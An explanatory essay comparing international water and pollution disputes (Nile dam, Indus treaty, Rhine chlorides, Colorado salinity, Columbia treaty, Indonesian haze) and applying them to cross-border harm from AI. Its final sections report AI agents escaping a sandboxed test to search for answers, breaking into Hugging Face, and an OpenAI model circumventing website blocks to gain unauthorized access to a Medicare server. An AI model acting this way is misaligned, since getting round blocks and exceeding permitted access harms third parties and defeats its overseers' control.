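According to the United Nations press release on the debate, Turkey objected that the text did not mention a state's sovereignty over the part of a river in its territory, and that it failed to put equitable use above the duty not to cause significant harm. China also complained about sovereignty, and said the text imposed more obligations on upstream states than on downstream ones. Both opposed compulsory procedures for settling disputes. Burundi did not speak. ABP's *The national assembly has passed the bill ratifying the framework agreement* (2023) reported that when Burundi ratified a separate Nile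 agreement that year, its government complained that older treaties had made upstream countries "mere spectators". That doesn't establish why Burundi voted no in 1997.

Turkey and Ethiopia particularly disliked the rules on planned projects. A state planning a dam that may significantly harm a neighbour must notify it, normally wait six months for a reply, and consult if the neighbour objects. With extensions, the neighbour can delay the work for about eighteen months. That is longer than most governments would like, but it isn't a veto, and the rule is fairly close to the Lake Lanoux decision. The objection to compulsory dispute settlement was weaker still. Salman and Eckstein (2014) explained in *Concluding Thoughts on the Implications of the Entry into Force* that the only procedure a state must accept is impartial fact-finding, whose report it must consider in good faith. Pakistan, which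 is downstream of India, had the opposite reservation because it wanted settlement to be binding.

Did position on the river predict the votes? The roll call gives this picture for six rivers, leaving out countries that were absent or not recorded:

| River | Mainly upstream | Mainly downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Tigris and Euphrates | Turkey against | Syria for |
| Mekong | China against | Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam for |
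| Nile | Burundi against; Ethiopia, Rwanda and Tanzania abstained; Kenya for | Sudan for; Egypt abstained |
| Indus | China against; India abstained | Pakistan abstained |
| Ganges | Nepal for; India abstained | Bangladesh for |
| Rio Grande | United States for | Mexico for |

The first two rivers fit the prediction. The Nile and the Indus do not, because Egypt and Pakistan, which depend heavily on water from upstream, did not support a convention that upstream states thought favoured downstream states. Salman and Eckstein explain that some downstream states feared the convention made the duty not to cause harm subordinate to equitable use. They agree with this reading but deny that it favours upstream states. Tanzania's delegate announced a vote against the convention, but Tanzania was recorded as abstaining.

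Tian (2017), in *Rivers and reciprocity*, used data on cross-border flows and found that downstream states tended to support the convention, while upstream states tended to doubt or oppose it. The tendency seems real, but it explains the three votes against much better than the 103 in favour, many of which came from countries with little at stake on any shared river.

The same is true of the countries that later joined. *The Watercourses Convention, Hydro-hegemony and Transboundary Water Issues* (2016) described the 36 parties at that time as mostly downstream. But a table in Eckstein's *Ratification of the UN Watercourses Convention* (2015) classifies only nine of the 36 as lower or mostly lower. Six were upper or mostly upper, twelve were mixed, and nine, including Britain, Denmark and Qatar, were neither. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, these last nine were bystanders, which gave up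 almost nothing by joining.

Even so, the convention needed 35 parties to enter into force, which took seventeen years. By the end of 2005 it had 14. UN Watercourses Convention's *The barriers to entry into force* attributes the delay to the fact that no government or international body championed the convention before the environmental group WWF began a campaign in 2006. Vietnam became the thirty-fifth party in May 2014, and the convention took effect on 17 August.

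Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty record, listed 43 parties to the *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* in October 2026. Malawi, the newest, joined that August and declared that the convention does not diminish its sovereignty over Lake Malawi. China, Turkey, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh have not joined, nor has any country in the Nile basin. The United States, Canada and Mexico have not joined either, although they sponsored the resolution adopting it. In the series of essays that Salman and Eckstein concluded, Richard Paisley and Taylor Henshaw suggested that these three governments may consider their existing bilateral commissions sufficient. In the same series, Patricia Wouters counted some 40 major rivers that China shares, as the upstream state, with 14 neighbours, and noted that no treaty covers those flowing south from its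 territory. Because so many states have not joined, the convention has no force on many of the rivers where it would matter most.

### Egypt's long advantage on the Nile

Ethiopia's highlands supply about 85 per cent of the Nile water that reaches Egypt, most of it through the Blue Nile. Egypt still had the stronger bargaining position for most of the twentieth century because it was richer, had built its dams at Aswan first, and had signed treaties with Britain and Sudan that left Ethiopia out.

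According to Ahram Online, a 1929 agreement with Britain, which then controlled much of the upper basin, let Egypt veto upstream projects. In 1959 Egypt and newly independent Sudan divided the Nile's water. Egypt took 55.5 billion cubic metres a year and Sudan 18.5 billion, together 74 billion of an average flow that ABP puts at 85 billion. Evaporation accounted for most of the rest, so the agreement left practically nothing for other countries.

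Ethiopia was not a party to either agreement and says that neither binds it. Treaties ordinarily bind only their parties. Egypt has a better argument from a 1902 treaty, in which Emperor Menelik II promised Britain not to build works that would "arrest" the flow of the Blue Nile without British and Sudanese consent. Ethiopian lawyers have disputed that the treaty is still in force and argued that "arrest" means stopping the river altogether. No court has ruled on the dispute.

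Egypt built the Aswan High Dam in the 1960s without asking Ethiopia, which had formally reserved its rights to the water. According to Zeitoun, Egypt then blocked upstream projects for as long as the balance of power favoured it. Lenders were reluctant to finance dams that Egypt opposed. Meanwhile, Egypt's population and irrigated farmland grew, which increased the existing water use that it could later ask other states to respect.

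The upstream countries tried to replace the old agreements with a new one for the whole basin. The negotiations stalled over a clause on water security. Egypt and Sudan wanted members to promise not to harm the "current uses and rights" of any other Nile state, and the upstream countries refused because this would have confirmed the 1959 shares. They also resisted a duty to notify Egypt of their projects. According to the International Water Law Project, they saw it as a way for Egypt and Sudan to revive their claim to a veto. In May 2010 Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda signed the new agreement anyway. According to Kana Television's *Why the Upstream Nile States Keep Voting the Same Way*, six upstream countries had ratified it by 2024, enough to bring it into force that October.

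The downstream states, Egypt and Sudan, have not joined the Nile treaty that the upstream states made. The roles were reversed in the acid rain negotiations, where the victims made a treaty and the largest source in western Europe stayed out.

### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, near the Sudanese border, in April 2011, during Egypt's revolution. It funded the dam largely through state bank loans, public money and bonds sold to its citizens, so Egypt could no longer stop the project by discouraging foreign lenders. The dam can generate about 5,150 megawatts. Its reservoir can hold about 74 billion cubic metres, equal to the total annual share of the Nile that Egypt and Sudan assigned themselves in 1959.

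Egypt bases its case on its dependence on the Nile, which supplies over 90 per cent of the fresh water in a country with more than 100 million people and negligible rain. Ethiopia had to hold back water to fill the dam and can hold back more in later years, though the dam does not consume water as irrigation would. Egyptian officials worry most about a multi-year drought, when Ethiopia might want to keep its reservoir high for electricity while Egypt's reserve at Aswan runs down. They want binding rules on releases and binding dispute settlement because they don't think a country can plan its food supply around a promise of goodwill.

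Ethiopia answers that it provides most of the water and has used hardly any of it. Tens of millions of Ethiopians have no electricity. Water that passes through turbines continues downstream, and a steadier flow could reduce floods in Sudan and the silt that clogs its reservoirs. Ethiopia's deeper objection is to guaranteeing a fixed quantity in dry years. Such a guarantee would work like a water quota and make Ethiopia responsible for protecting shares that it never accepted. If Ethiopia later wanted to irrigate land above the dam, it would have to use whatever water remained.

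Both arguments are strong. The principle of equitable use gives Ethiopia a right to develop the river and Egypt's existing population a claim to protection, but it does not determine how much water Ethiopia must release in the fourth year of a drought.

In March 2015 the leaders of Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed a Declaration of Principles in Khartoum. They endorsed both equitable use and the duty not to cause significant harm, and promised to agree on rules for filling and operating the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. Egypt had in effect accepted the dam. But the declaration let the governments work on the rules during construction, and Ethiopia concluded that it could begin filling before they had finished, which Egypt disputed. The declaration allowed mediation only if all three governments asked for it, so it offered little help in resolving the disagreement.

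Egypt and Ethiopia disagreed partly over how fast Ethiopia should fill its reservoir on the Blue Nile. In 2019 Egypt asked for a guaranteed release of at least 40 billion cubic metres a year. The river carries about 49 billion in an average year, so Ethiopia could have stored about 9 billion a year and would have needed roughly eight years to fill the reservoir, even without a drought. Ethiopia wanted to fill it faster if the rains were good.

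The United States and the World Bank joined the talks over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in late 2019. In February 2020 Egypt initialled an American draft, but Ethiopia stayed away from the final meeting and accused the United States of taking Egypt's side. The remaining disagreements included how much water Ethiopia would release during long droughts and whether dispute settlement would be binding. Ethiopia started filling the reservoir in July and continued in the following rainy seasons, even though the United States suspended some aid to Ethiopia after the first filling. Further talks under the African Union failed in April 2021, and another round ended without agreement in December 2023.

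The dam produced its first electricity in February 2022, and Ethiopia inaugurated it on 9 September 2025. Egypt avoided a severe shortage during the filling, probably because the rains were mostly good and Egypt had plenty of water stored at Aswan. The dam has not yet operated through a long drought, which is what Egypt fears most.

By late 2026 Egypt and Ethiopia still disagreed about how to negotiate over the dam. In June Egypt's water minister, Hani Sewilam, said Egypt had officially suspended the negotiations, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt reaffirms position on returning to GERD negotiations* (2026). In July the Ethiopian minister Habtamu Itefa dismissed Egypt's complaints as unfounded and urged it to return to the frameworks they had already agreed, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Rejects Egypt's Latest GERD Accusations, Again Urges Return to Negotiated Framework* (2026).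 The United States offered to mediate again in August. In October the Egyptian prime minister said he was committed to a diplomatic solution, according to The National's *Egypt committed to diplomatic solution on Nile dam dispute with Ethiopia* (2026), but Sewilam said Egypt had exhausted every path of negotiation. President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi warned that Egypt would not accept a "fait accompli" that compromised its water security, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026).

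### What building first changes

To a large extent, Egypt already faces a fait accompli. In 2011 it could still argue about whether Ethiopia should build the dam, where, and how large it should be. After 2015 it was arguing about how fast Ethiopia should fill the reservoir and how to operate it. Each rainy season from 2020 left less of the filling to negotiate. Now that the reservoir has been filled, the main subjects left are drought releases, data exchange and any further dams.

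Delay therefore helped Ethiopia, which could build during the talks and had little to lose if they failed. Egypt's threats also became less credible as the reservoir filled, because destroying a full dam would cause a catastrophic flood in Sudan. Egypt had benefited in the same way from its own dam at Aswan, where the farms that grew up around it turned a disputed use of the river into an established one.

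A full reservoir may make one part of the bargain easier, though. During filling, every cubic metre released to Egypt postponed some of Ethiopia's electricity. Now the dam holds a reserve that could help Egypt through a drought, and releasing it through the turbines generates power. Ethiopia would still give up some electricity later, when the reservoir was lower, and fear setting a precedent for a quota. But it would lose less than in 2020, and a payment or a power contract might make up for the loss.

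### India and the Indus

India's conduct on the Indus raises the separate worry for downstream states that an upstream state may accept limits and later withdraw from them. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped to negotiate, gave India the basin's three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80 per cent of the water. India may use the western rivers for limited irrigation and for hydroelectric plants that meet strict design rules. The treaty survived three wars between the two countries.

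On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably ended its support for cross-border terrorism. India had already been asking to renegotiate the treaty, citing population growth and its need for clean energy. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

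Victim states are usually the ones that use issue linkage, but in this case India, the upstream state, used it. India regards itself as the victim of terrorism from Pakistan and responded by using the river, where it has the advantage.

The legal justification is doubtful. The treaty has no clause that lets one party suspend it, and it remains in force until the two governments replace it with another treaty. Pakistan had earlier asked a court of arbitration to rule on Indian hydroelectric plants, and in June 2025 the court held that it still had jurisdiction despite India's announcement. In August it ruled that India must generally let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's unrestricted use. India considers the court unlawfully constituted and took no part in the case. Its home minister, Amit Shah, said in June that India would never restore the treaty, and India had not resumed cooperation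 by early 2026.

India has too little storage on the western rivers to cut off Pakistan's water. Pakistan's immediate losses are in information and timing. India stopped the regular exchange of river data, and in May 2025 it flushed sediment from two reservoirs on the Chenab outside the season the treaty allows. When floods threatened in August, it sent warnings through its embassy rather than the treaty's commission. India has also said it will speed up hydroelectric projects on the western rivers. If these include large reservoirs that the treaty would have forbidden, Pakistan may have to bargain over how India operates them, as Egypt now does with Ethiopia, even if India returns to the treaty.

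## What did downstream states give to get an agreement?

Downstream states have paid their upstream neighbours or made other concessions to get agreements. The Netherlands helped pay to keep French salt out of the Rhine. Mexico accepted cleaner Colorado River water without compensation for its lost crops. On the Columbia, the United States paid Canada for flood protection and gave it half of the extra electricity that Canadian dams made possible. Egypt could in principle pay Ethiopia to release more water in a drought.

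| | Rhine | Colorado | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upstream state** | France | United States | Canada |
| **Problem** | Salt from potash mines | Salty drainage from farms | Floods, which Canada did not cause |
| **Stronger side** | France, though not by much | United States | United States |
| **What the downstream state gave** | 34 per cent of the cost | Its demand for damages, and a route for the drainage | US$64.4 million and half of the extra power |
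| **Result** | France stored little salt | Salinity has stayed within the limit in recent years | Sixty years of cooperation, then a stalled renewal |

### Dutch money for French salt

The state-owned potash mines of Alsace dug up rock that was about a quarter potassium chloride, which they sold as fertilizer. More than half was common salt, which they discharged as waste into the Rhine from 1931. The Dutch learned of this by accident, when two men from their drinking water companies noticed suspiciously large pipes at a French factory (Dieperink 2010, *International water negotiations under asymmetry, Lessons from the Rhine chlorides dispute settlement*).

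The Netherlands took about 65 per cent of its fresh water from the Rhine and used some of it to keep seawater out of its canals and lakes. Salt spoiled the taste of drinking water, corroded pipes and damaged greenhouse crops. The mines were the largest of several sources, contributing 85 of the 265 kilograms of chloride that crossed the Dutch border every second in 1960. French and German soda factories added 55 and coal mines in the Ruhr 45, while the other 80 came from household waste water and natural salt. France and Germany refused a Dutch request to freeze the total at its 1954 level. They blamed the Dutch salt problem on the country's low delta and brackish groundwater.

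By the early 1970s Dutch negotiators had quietly dropped the polluter-pays principle and offered to share the cost. In December 1976 the Rhine states signed a convention under which France would cut its mines' discharge by 60 kilograms a second. It would cut the first 20 by injecting brine into rock 1,800 metres underground, at a cost of 132 million francs (about €20 million). The Netherlands would pay 34 per cent of this, Germany and France 30 per cent each, and Switzerland 6 per cent. The Dutch share was therefore about 45 million francs, 5 million more than France's.

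The Dutch paid because their alternatives were poor. France could keep using the river for free, and the mines, a major employer in Alsace, were said to be too weak financially to pay for cutting their discharges. Dutch diplomats looked for another issue on which France needed their support, but on European farm policy, for example, the two countries were on the same side. The diplomats also doubted that an international court would find the discharges unlawful. Experts had estimated the damage to the Netherlands at about 25 million guilders, or €11 million, so contributing made economic sense.

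The money did not settle the matter, because it went to the French government and the opposition came from Alsace. Residents feared that the brine would spoil their groundwater, and they already resented the region's unemployment, motorways and nuclear power stations. In December 1979 the French government decided not to submit the convention to parliament because it expected to lose the vote. The Netherlands recalled its ambassador for consultations. The Netherlands and Germany left their contributions with France to show that they had not given up, but Switzerland took its money back in 1981.

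A panel with two experts chosen by the Alsatian authorities eventually found that injection was possible, and the French parliament approved the convention. The Dutch government's treaty record, *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution by chlorides* (1976), dates France's ratification to February 1984 and the convention's entry into force to July 1985, more than eight years after signature. The plan still failed, because the rock at one site could not absorb enough brine and protesters occupied the other. France stored some of the salt on the mines' own land instead.

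France proposed temporarily storing the remaining 40 kilograms a second, at a cost of 816 million francs. The Dutch minister refused in October 1988. She was now more worried about other pollutants, growers had switched to rainwater and less sensitive crops, and France intended to put the stored salt back into the river after 1998. The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine records that the ministers' conference rejected the second phase as too inefficient and too costly.

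A protocol signed in September 1991 replaced it with a cheaper plan. France would store salt only when the chloride concentration at the Dutch border exceeded 200 milligrams a litre, and would stop if the cost reached 400 million francs. Up to another 100 million francs would pay for diverting salty water from a Dutch polder away from Lake IJssel, a source of drinking water. The four countries split the cost of both projects in the same percentages as before, so the upstream states were now paying two thirds of the cost of works in the Netherlands.

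The Rhine carried more water than expected in the 1990s, which diluted the salt, so France stored only about 1 million tons instead of the 5.1 million on which the negotiators had based their costs. The Netherlands had paid in advance and wanted the surplus back. It calculated the surplus using the protocol's rate of 61.5 francs a ton, while France used its actual cost, which it put at about 167.5 francs a ton. The actual cost was higher because the fixed costs were spread over so little salt.

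The tribunal agreed with the Netherlands in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Case Concerning the Auditing of Accounts* (2004) and ordered France to repay €18.1 million immediately. It also held that the polluter-pays principle was not part of general international law. The French arbitrator, Gilbert Guillaume, accepted the tribunal's reading of the text but called the result unreasonable. He estimated that the Netherlands would pay 21 per cent of the real cost instead of 34, and France 57 per cent instead of 30.

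The storage that the Netherlands helped pay for reduced the mines' discharge by an average of about 3.8 kilograms a second, roughly 1 per cent of the load at the border when it peaked in 1985. The average understates the benefit, because the aim was to avoid very salty water on days of low flow. Dieperink attributes most of the fall in the load to other causes, including lower discharges from other mines and factories, and milder winters in which councils put less salt on the roads. The last Alsatian potash mine closed in the early 2000s. On Guillaume's figures, the Dutch share of the storage cost was only about €5 million, so the Netherlands did not lose much. The polder works were probably a better use of money, because engineers expected them to lower the chloride in Lake IJssel by about 30 milligrams a litre and no one in Alsace could obstruct them.

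Meanwhile, three Dutch growers had sued the mines in a Rotterdam court in 1974. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that victims of cross-border pollution could sue where the damage occurred, and the growers later won favourable decisions in the Dutch courts. They could do this because the European Community had common rules on jurisdiction and on enforcing judgments, which most downstream farmers elsewhere do not have.

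### Why the United States cleaned up Mexico's water

Mexico paid nothing to get an agreement on the Colorado River's salinity with the United States, its far stronger neighbour. A 1944 treaty guaranteed Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year (about 1.85 billion cubic metres) but set no limit on its salinity. In 1961 the Wellton-Mohawk irrigation district in Arizona began pumping salty groundwater from under its fields into the river just above the border. The salinity of the water reaching Mexico rose from about 800 parts per million in 1960 to 1,500 in 1962, and farmers in the Mexicali Valley lost crops.

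The two governments tried temporary remedies for a decade. In June 1972 Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, raised the matter with Richard Nixon in Washington and in a speech to Congress. Nixon promised a "definitive, equitable and just solution" and appointed a former attorney general, Herbert Brownell, to find one. He also ordered immediate steps, which narrowed the gap in salinity between American and Mexican water by a quarter within a week, so the United States could evidently have done more sooner.

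Under the settlement, the International Boundary and Water Commission's *Minute No. 242* (1973), most of the water that Mexico receives may be saltier than the water that reaches Imperial Dam, the last major American diversion point. The average difference over a year may be no more than 115 parts per million, plus or minus 30. The settlement kept the figure of 115 even though Mexico's foreign secretary, Emilio Rabasa, had told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that it was unacceptable, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

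The agreement limits how much saltier the water delivered to Mexico can be than the water at Imperial Dam, so it protects Mexico from salt added by Wellton-Mohawk but not from salt added farther upstream. The United States could deliver water with up to 865 parts per million of salt if the water at Imperial Dam contained 720, and up to 1,045 if it contained 900. The limit also does not cover about 140,000 acre-feet that Mexico receives elsewhere on the border, whose salinity only has to stay about the same as before.

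The United States also agreed to pay for a concrete drain to carry the Wellton-Mohawk water through Mexico to a marsh near the Gulf of California, and to give some aid to the Mexicali Valley. In return, Mexico let the drain cross its territory and accepted the terms as the "permanent and definitive solution". Each country limited its groundwater pumping near the border.

American officials had several reasons to settle, which they weighed in internal papers. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger called salinity the most troublesome issue in relations with Mexico. This explains why the White House took an interest, but salinity had already strained relations for more than ten years without a settlement.

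The risk of a lawsuit was a stronger motive. Estimates of Mexico's possible claim for crop losses ran as high as $144 million, and Kissinger warned of "international litigation which we will lose", though he was arguing for Brownell's plan and had reason to stress the danger. The United States had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, but reserved the right to decide for itself which disputes were domestic. It might have tried to use that reservation to keep Mexico out of court, but calling a treaty dispute domestic would have been embarrassing, and officials clearly did not want to test it. In a second memorandum, in August 1973, Kissinger recommended the final agreement, put its cost at $110–130 million over four years, and noted that neither side had offered or demanded cash damages. Mexico had in effect given up a claim that might have been worth as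 much as the whole programme.

Domestic politics determined how the United States would meet the limit. The cheapest remedy might have been to take some of the Wellton-Mohawk fields out of production, but Congress had to vote the money, and the seven basin states had great influence there. Brownell proposed some reduction in acreage but relied mainly on a federal plant to desalt the drainage water, so that the states would not have to give up much of their own water. Nixon's budget office objected that polluters should bear part of the cost, and feared that the plant would encourage the states to seek a $1 billion programme of similar works. Kissinger replied that the states' support was critical. Nixon sided with him, so American taxpayers paid for the solution instead of the farmers who caused the problem or the Mexicans who suffered from it.

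Brownell estimated that the desalting plant would cost $42 million, but by 1991 it had cost about $206 million. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Visits Yuma Desalting Plant, Praises Progress of Year-Long Pilot Program* gives 1992 as the year it was completed. The plant ran briefly in 1993 and 2007, and a year-long trial began in 2010. Audubon's *Vital Bird Habitat in the Colorado River Delta at Risk* estimates that running it at a third of its capacity for twenty years would cost $670 million or more. The United States has met the limit mainly by using the drain, which was supposed to be temporary. The drainage water created a large wetland in Mexico, the Ciénega de Santa Clara, which Audubon fears would collapse if the plant reopened.

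For Mexico, the limit has mattered more than the plant. According to the International Boundary and Water Commission's *Colorado River Salinity Operations* (2026), the difference in 2024 was 138 parts per million by the American measurement and 125 by the Mexican one, both within the permitted range. The water is still salty, at about 860 parts per million, but most of the salt is already in the river at Imperial Dam.

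### What the United States bought on the Columbia

The Columbia River flows from British Columbia into the United States. In 1948 it flooded and destroyed Vanport, a city of about 18,500 people near Portland. Reservoirs in Canada's mountains could hold back spring meltwater and release it later, when American power stations could use it. Canada had not caused the flood, so the United States was paying for a benefit, whereas the Dutch were paying France to stop doing harm. This made the bargain easier because neither country had to admit fault and the joint project produced benefits to share.

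Under the Columbia River Treaty, signed in January 1961 and in force from September 1964, Canada built three dams with 15.5 million acre-feet of storage. The United States paid US$64.4 million for sixty years of flood control, which was half the estimated value of the damage prevented. It also owed Canada half of the additional power:

*Canadian share = ½ × (power American dams could generate with Canadian storage − power they could generate without it)*

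For example, if American dams could generate 1,000 megawatts without the storage and 1,400 with it, Canada would receive 200. Engineers calculate both figures in advance from a model of the river, so Canada loses nothing if an American utility runs its dams badly.

British Columbia delayed ratification because its premier, W. A. C. Bennett, wanted cash to build the dams. Canada then sold its share of the power for the first thirty years to American utilities for about US$254 million. The reservoirs displaced more than 2,000 people in Canada and flooded farms and Indigenous sites. The governments did not consult the First Nations and left salmon out of the treaty.

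American utilities have long complained that the formula gives Canada too much. It is based on the dams producing as much power as possible, although operators now spill water past the turbines to help young salmon. The US government also had reason to renegotiate, because the flood control it had bought expired in September 2024. It can still ask Canada to hold back water, but it must first use its own reservoirs and then pay Canada's costs.

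In July 2024 Canada and the United States reached an agreement in principle. Canada's share of the power would fall by more than a third at once and by about half by 2033. In return, Canada would have more freedom in running its dams, and the United States would pay it US$37.6 million a year until 2044, adjusted for inflation, for 3.6 million acre-feet of planned flood storage.

The Government of British Columbia (2025) announced in March that the Trump administration had paused negotiations on an amended Columbia River Treaty during a broad review of its international engagement. My Kootenay Now's *Canadians remain ready for United States' return to Columbia River Treaty negotiations* reported that Adrian Dix, the provincial minister responsible, said the pause was normal for a new administration but tariffs and threats to Canadian sovereignty were not. He said in OPB's *Canadian leaders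 hope trade negotiations won't derail Columbia River Treaty* (2025) that Canada did not plan to cancel the treaty. In June 2026 the province's treaty website, where it posted its *BC Hydro Operations Update Webinar* (2026), still listed an agreement in principle and a negotiating team but no amended treaty. The old treaty has no end date and remains in force, so both countries can wait, although American cities downstream have less certain flood protection than before 2024.

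### Indonesia's haze

Singapore and Malaysia gained much less from payment and persuasion. In dry years, companies and small farmers in Indonesia burn drained peatland to clear it for palm oil and pulpwood, and the wind carries the smoke to both countries. The governments of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, signed a haze agreement in 2002, which took effect the following year without Indonesia. Its members promise to prevent and monitor fires and to cooperate in putting them out. But the agreement has no penalties, contributions to its fund are voluntary, and members must settle disputes by consultation or negotiation.

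Singapore offered firefighting help and spent about S$1 million on a programme with the province of Jambi that began in 2007. This was tiny compared with the profits from cheaply cleared land, so it could hardly have changed the incentives. In June 2013 Singapore had its worst haze on record, and Indonesia's president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, apologized. The Indonesian parliament finally approved the agreement in September 2014, a month before he left office.

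Six weeks earlier, Singapore had passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act. It covers anyone whose conduct causes or contributes to haze in Singapore, even if they act entirely abroad. A court can fine a company up to S$100,000 for each day of haze, to a maximum of S$2 million, and victims can sue for damages. If satellite images and wind data link the smoke to a fire on a company's land, the court presumes that the company is responsible unless it proves otherwise. This presumption avoids some of the problems the United States had with proof in the Trail Smelter case.

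Singapore still has difficulty obtaining evidence and reaching defendants under its transboundary haze law. During the severe fires of 2015, its environment agency sent notices to six Indonesian companies and asked Asia Pulp & Paper, a large group with an office in Singapore, for information about its suppliers. When a director of one of the companies failed to attend an interview, the agency obtained a court warrant that would apply if he re-entered Singapore. Indonesia objected to a foreign government pursuing its citizens and gave little help in identifying who controlled the burning land. Singapore prosecuted no companies in the law's first ten years.

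The notices led several Singaporean supermarket chains to stop selling Asia Pulp & Paper's products in October 2015, which may have worried the group more than a S$2 million fine. Such pressure works only on companies that sell in Singapore or borrow from its banks, and many of those who light fires do neither.

Indonesia itself suffers most from the smoke. The World Bank estimated that the 2015 fires cost the country about US$16 billion. Afterwards the government created an agency to restore peatland and restricted new clearing. Severe fires returned in the dry year of 2019, but they burned less land than in 2015. The damage at home probably did more to change Indonesian policy than either the ASEAN agreement or Singapore's law. West Germany's policy had similarly changed because of damage to its own forests.

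### What made the river bargains possible

Mexico's success seems to contradict the theory that weak victims have to offer rewards, unless giving up a legal claim counts as one. It probably should, since the claim worried American officials and only Mexico could drop it. Mexico succeeded because it had something the upstream state wanted, and money is only the most obvious example. Side payments are common. Dieperink cites a study by Dinar that found them in 22 of 27 treaties on one-way pollution between states. But that count leaves out disputes that never led to a treaty, so it cannot show how often an offer of money fails.

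In the river cases, both governments could also check what they were getting. They could measure salt at the Dutch border and below Imperial Dam, and they agreed on a method for calculating power on the Columbia. The sources were few and known: a group of state-owned mines, one irrigation district and three planned dams. In Indonesia, thousands of people may light fires, companies dispute who controls the land, and the central government has limited power over the districts where the fires burn. If Jakarta were paid to prevent the fires, it might not be able to do so.

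France had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it had promised to inject brine underground in Alsace, where residents opposed it, and gave them nothing in return. Dutch money was meant to overcome the French government's objections, but for most of the 1980s it was those residents who had to be won over. The United States did more to win over its domestic opponents. Brownell consulted the basin states before Washington made its offer to Mexico, and under the plan the federal government paid so that the states could keep most of their water. On the Columbia, Bennett got his cash before Canada ratified the treaty.

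## Which countries are the sources and which the victims of AI harm?

Anyone with a map could tell which state was upstream on the Rhine or the Colorado. For AI, the closest equivalent is a list of the countries where the developers of the most capable models work.

### Where the developers are

The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The best models that anyone can download come from China. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes Chinese open models as cheaper than the American ones and almost as good. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European institutions.

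Computing capacity was even more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, of the computing power catalogued by March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent and China about 15 per cent. The catalogue covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines, so China's real share may be higher. Both counts are old for this industry, but no third country has caught up since.

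Britain and France both fall between host and importer. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but its parent company is American. British regulators could inspect the offices and question the staff, but Google could respond by moving the work. France has Mistral, which decides for itself what to release, but its models are less advanced than the American ones. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technical ability and diplomatic freedom to deal with both the United States and China.

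Many states that import AI would like to produce more of it. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a report by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a workshop held in June 2026, found that governments in the European Union, the Indo-Pacific and the Gulf were building computing clusters and training their own models. Many of these projects lack money and skilled staff.

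### Three routes across the border

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by browsing websites and running code. Of the routes by which AI does harm, this is the most like smoke, because agents can harm people who have never bought or agreed to anything. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that distributes AI models and data. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, OpenAI was testing the agents in an environment without internet access, but they got online and searched for the answers to their test. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026) lists other cases, including a German website that OpenAI agents had hijacked that spring and turned into a bulletin board for other agents. Anthropic had reported four incidents of its own by September.

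A service that a company sells abroad can also cause harm there. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Ohio can give the same advice in Nairobi. But the people who use it have chosen to, and their government can ban it or set conditions.

A country that relies on a foreign service can also lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). According to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, foreign governments worried less about what the models could do than about an American "kill switch". The International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm would not help them, because this kind of loss results from a policy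 decision.

The third route is open release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), people can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot recall the weights, so a host state that wants to prevent the harm has to act before publication. Open release also makes it harder to say which state is the source. A Chinese laboratory might release a model that someone in a third country alters and uses to attack a Kenyan bank. As with Indonesia's fires, thousands of people may be able to do the damage, and some of them may live in the victim state.

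Tran cites research that found open models five to twelve months behind closed ones. On that estimate, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model would be available to almost anyone within a year. Yet importing states have good reason to want open models, because they can adapt them to local languages and keep running them if a host cuts off access. A ban on releasing weights would take away some of the independence these states are trying to gain.

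### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. When Australian websites blocked the model, it looked for ways around the blocks, and on 18 June it gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

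Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare portal's server through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed the server's files, and created a small test file, but took no personal records.

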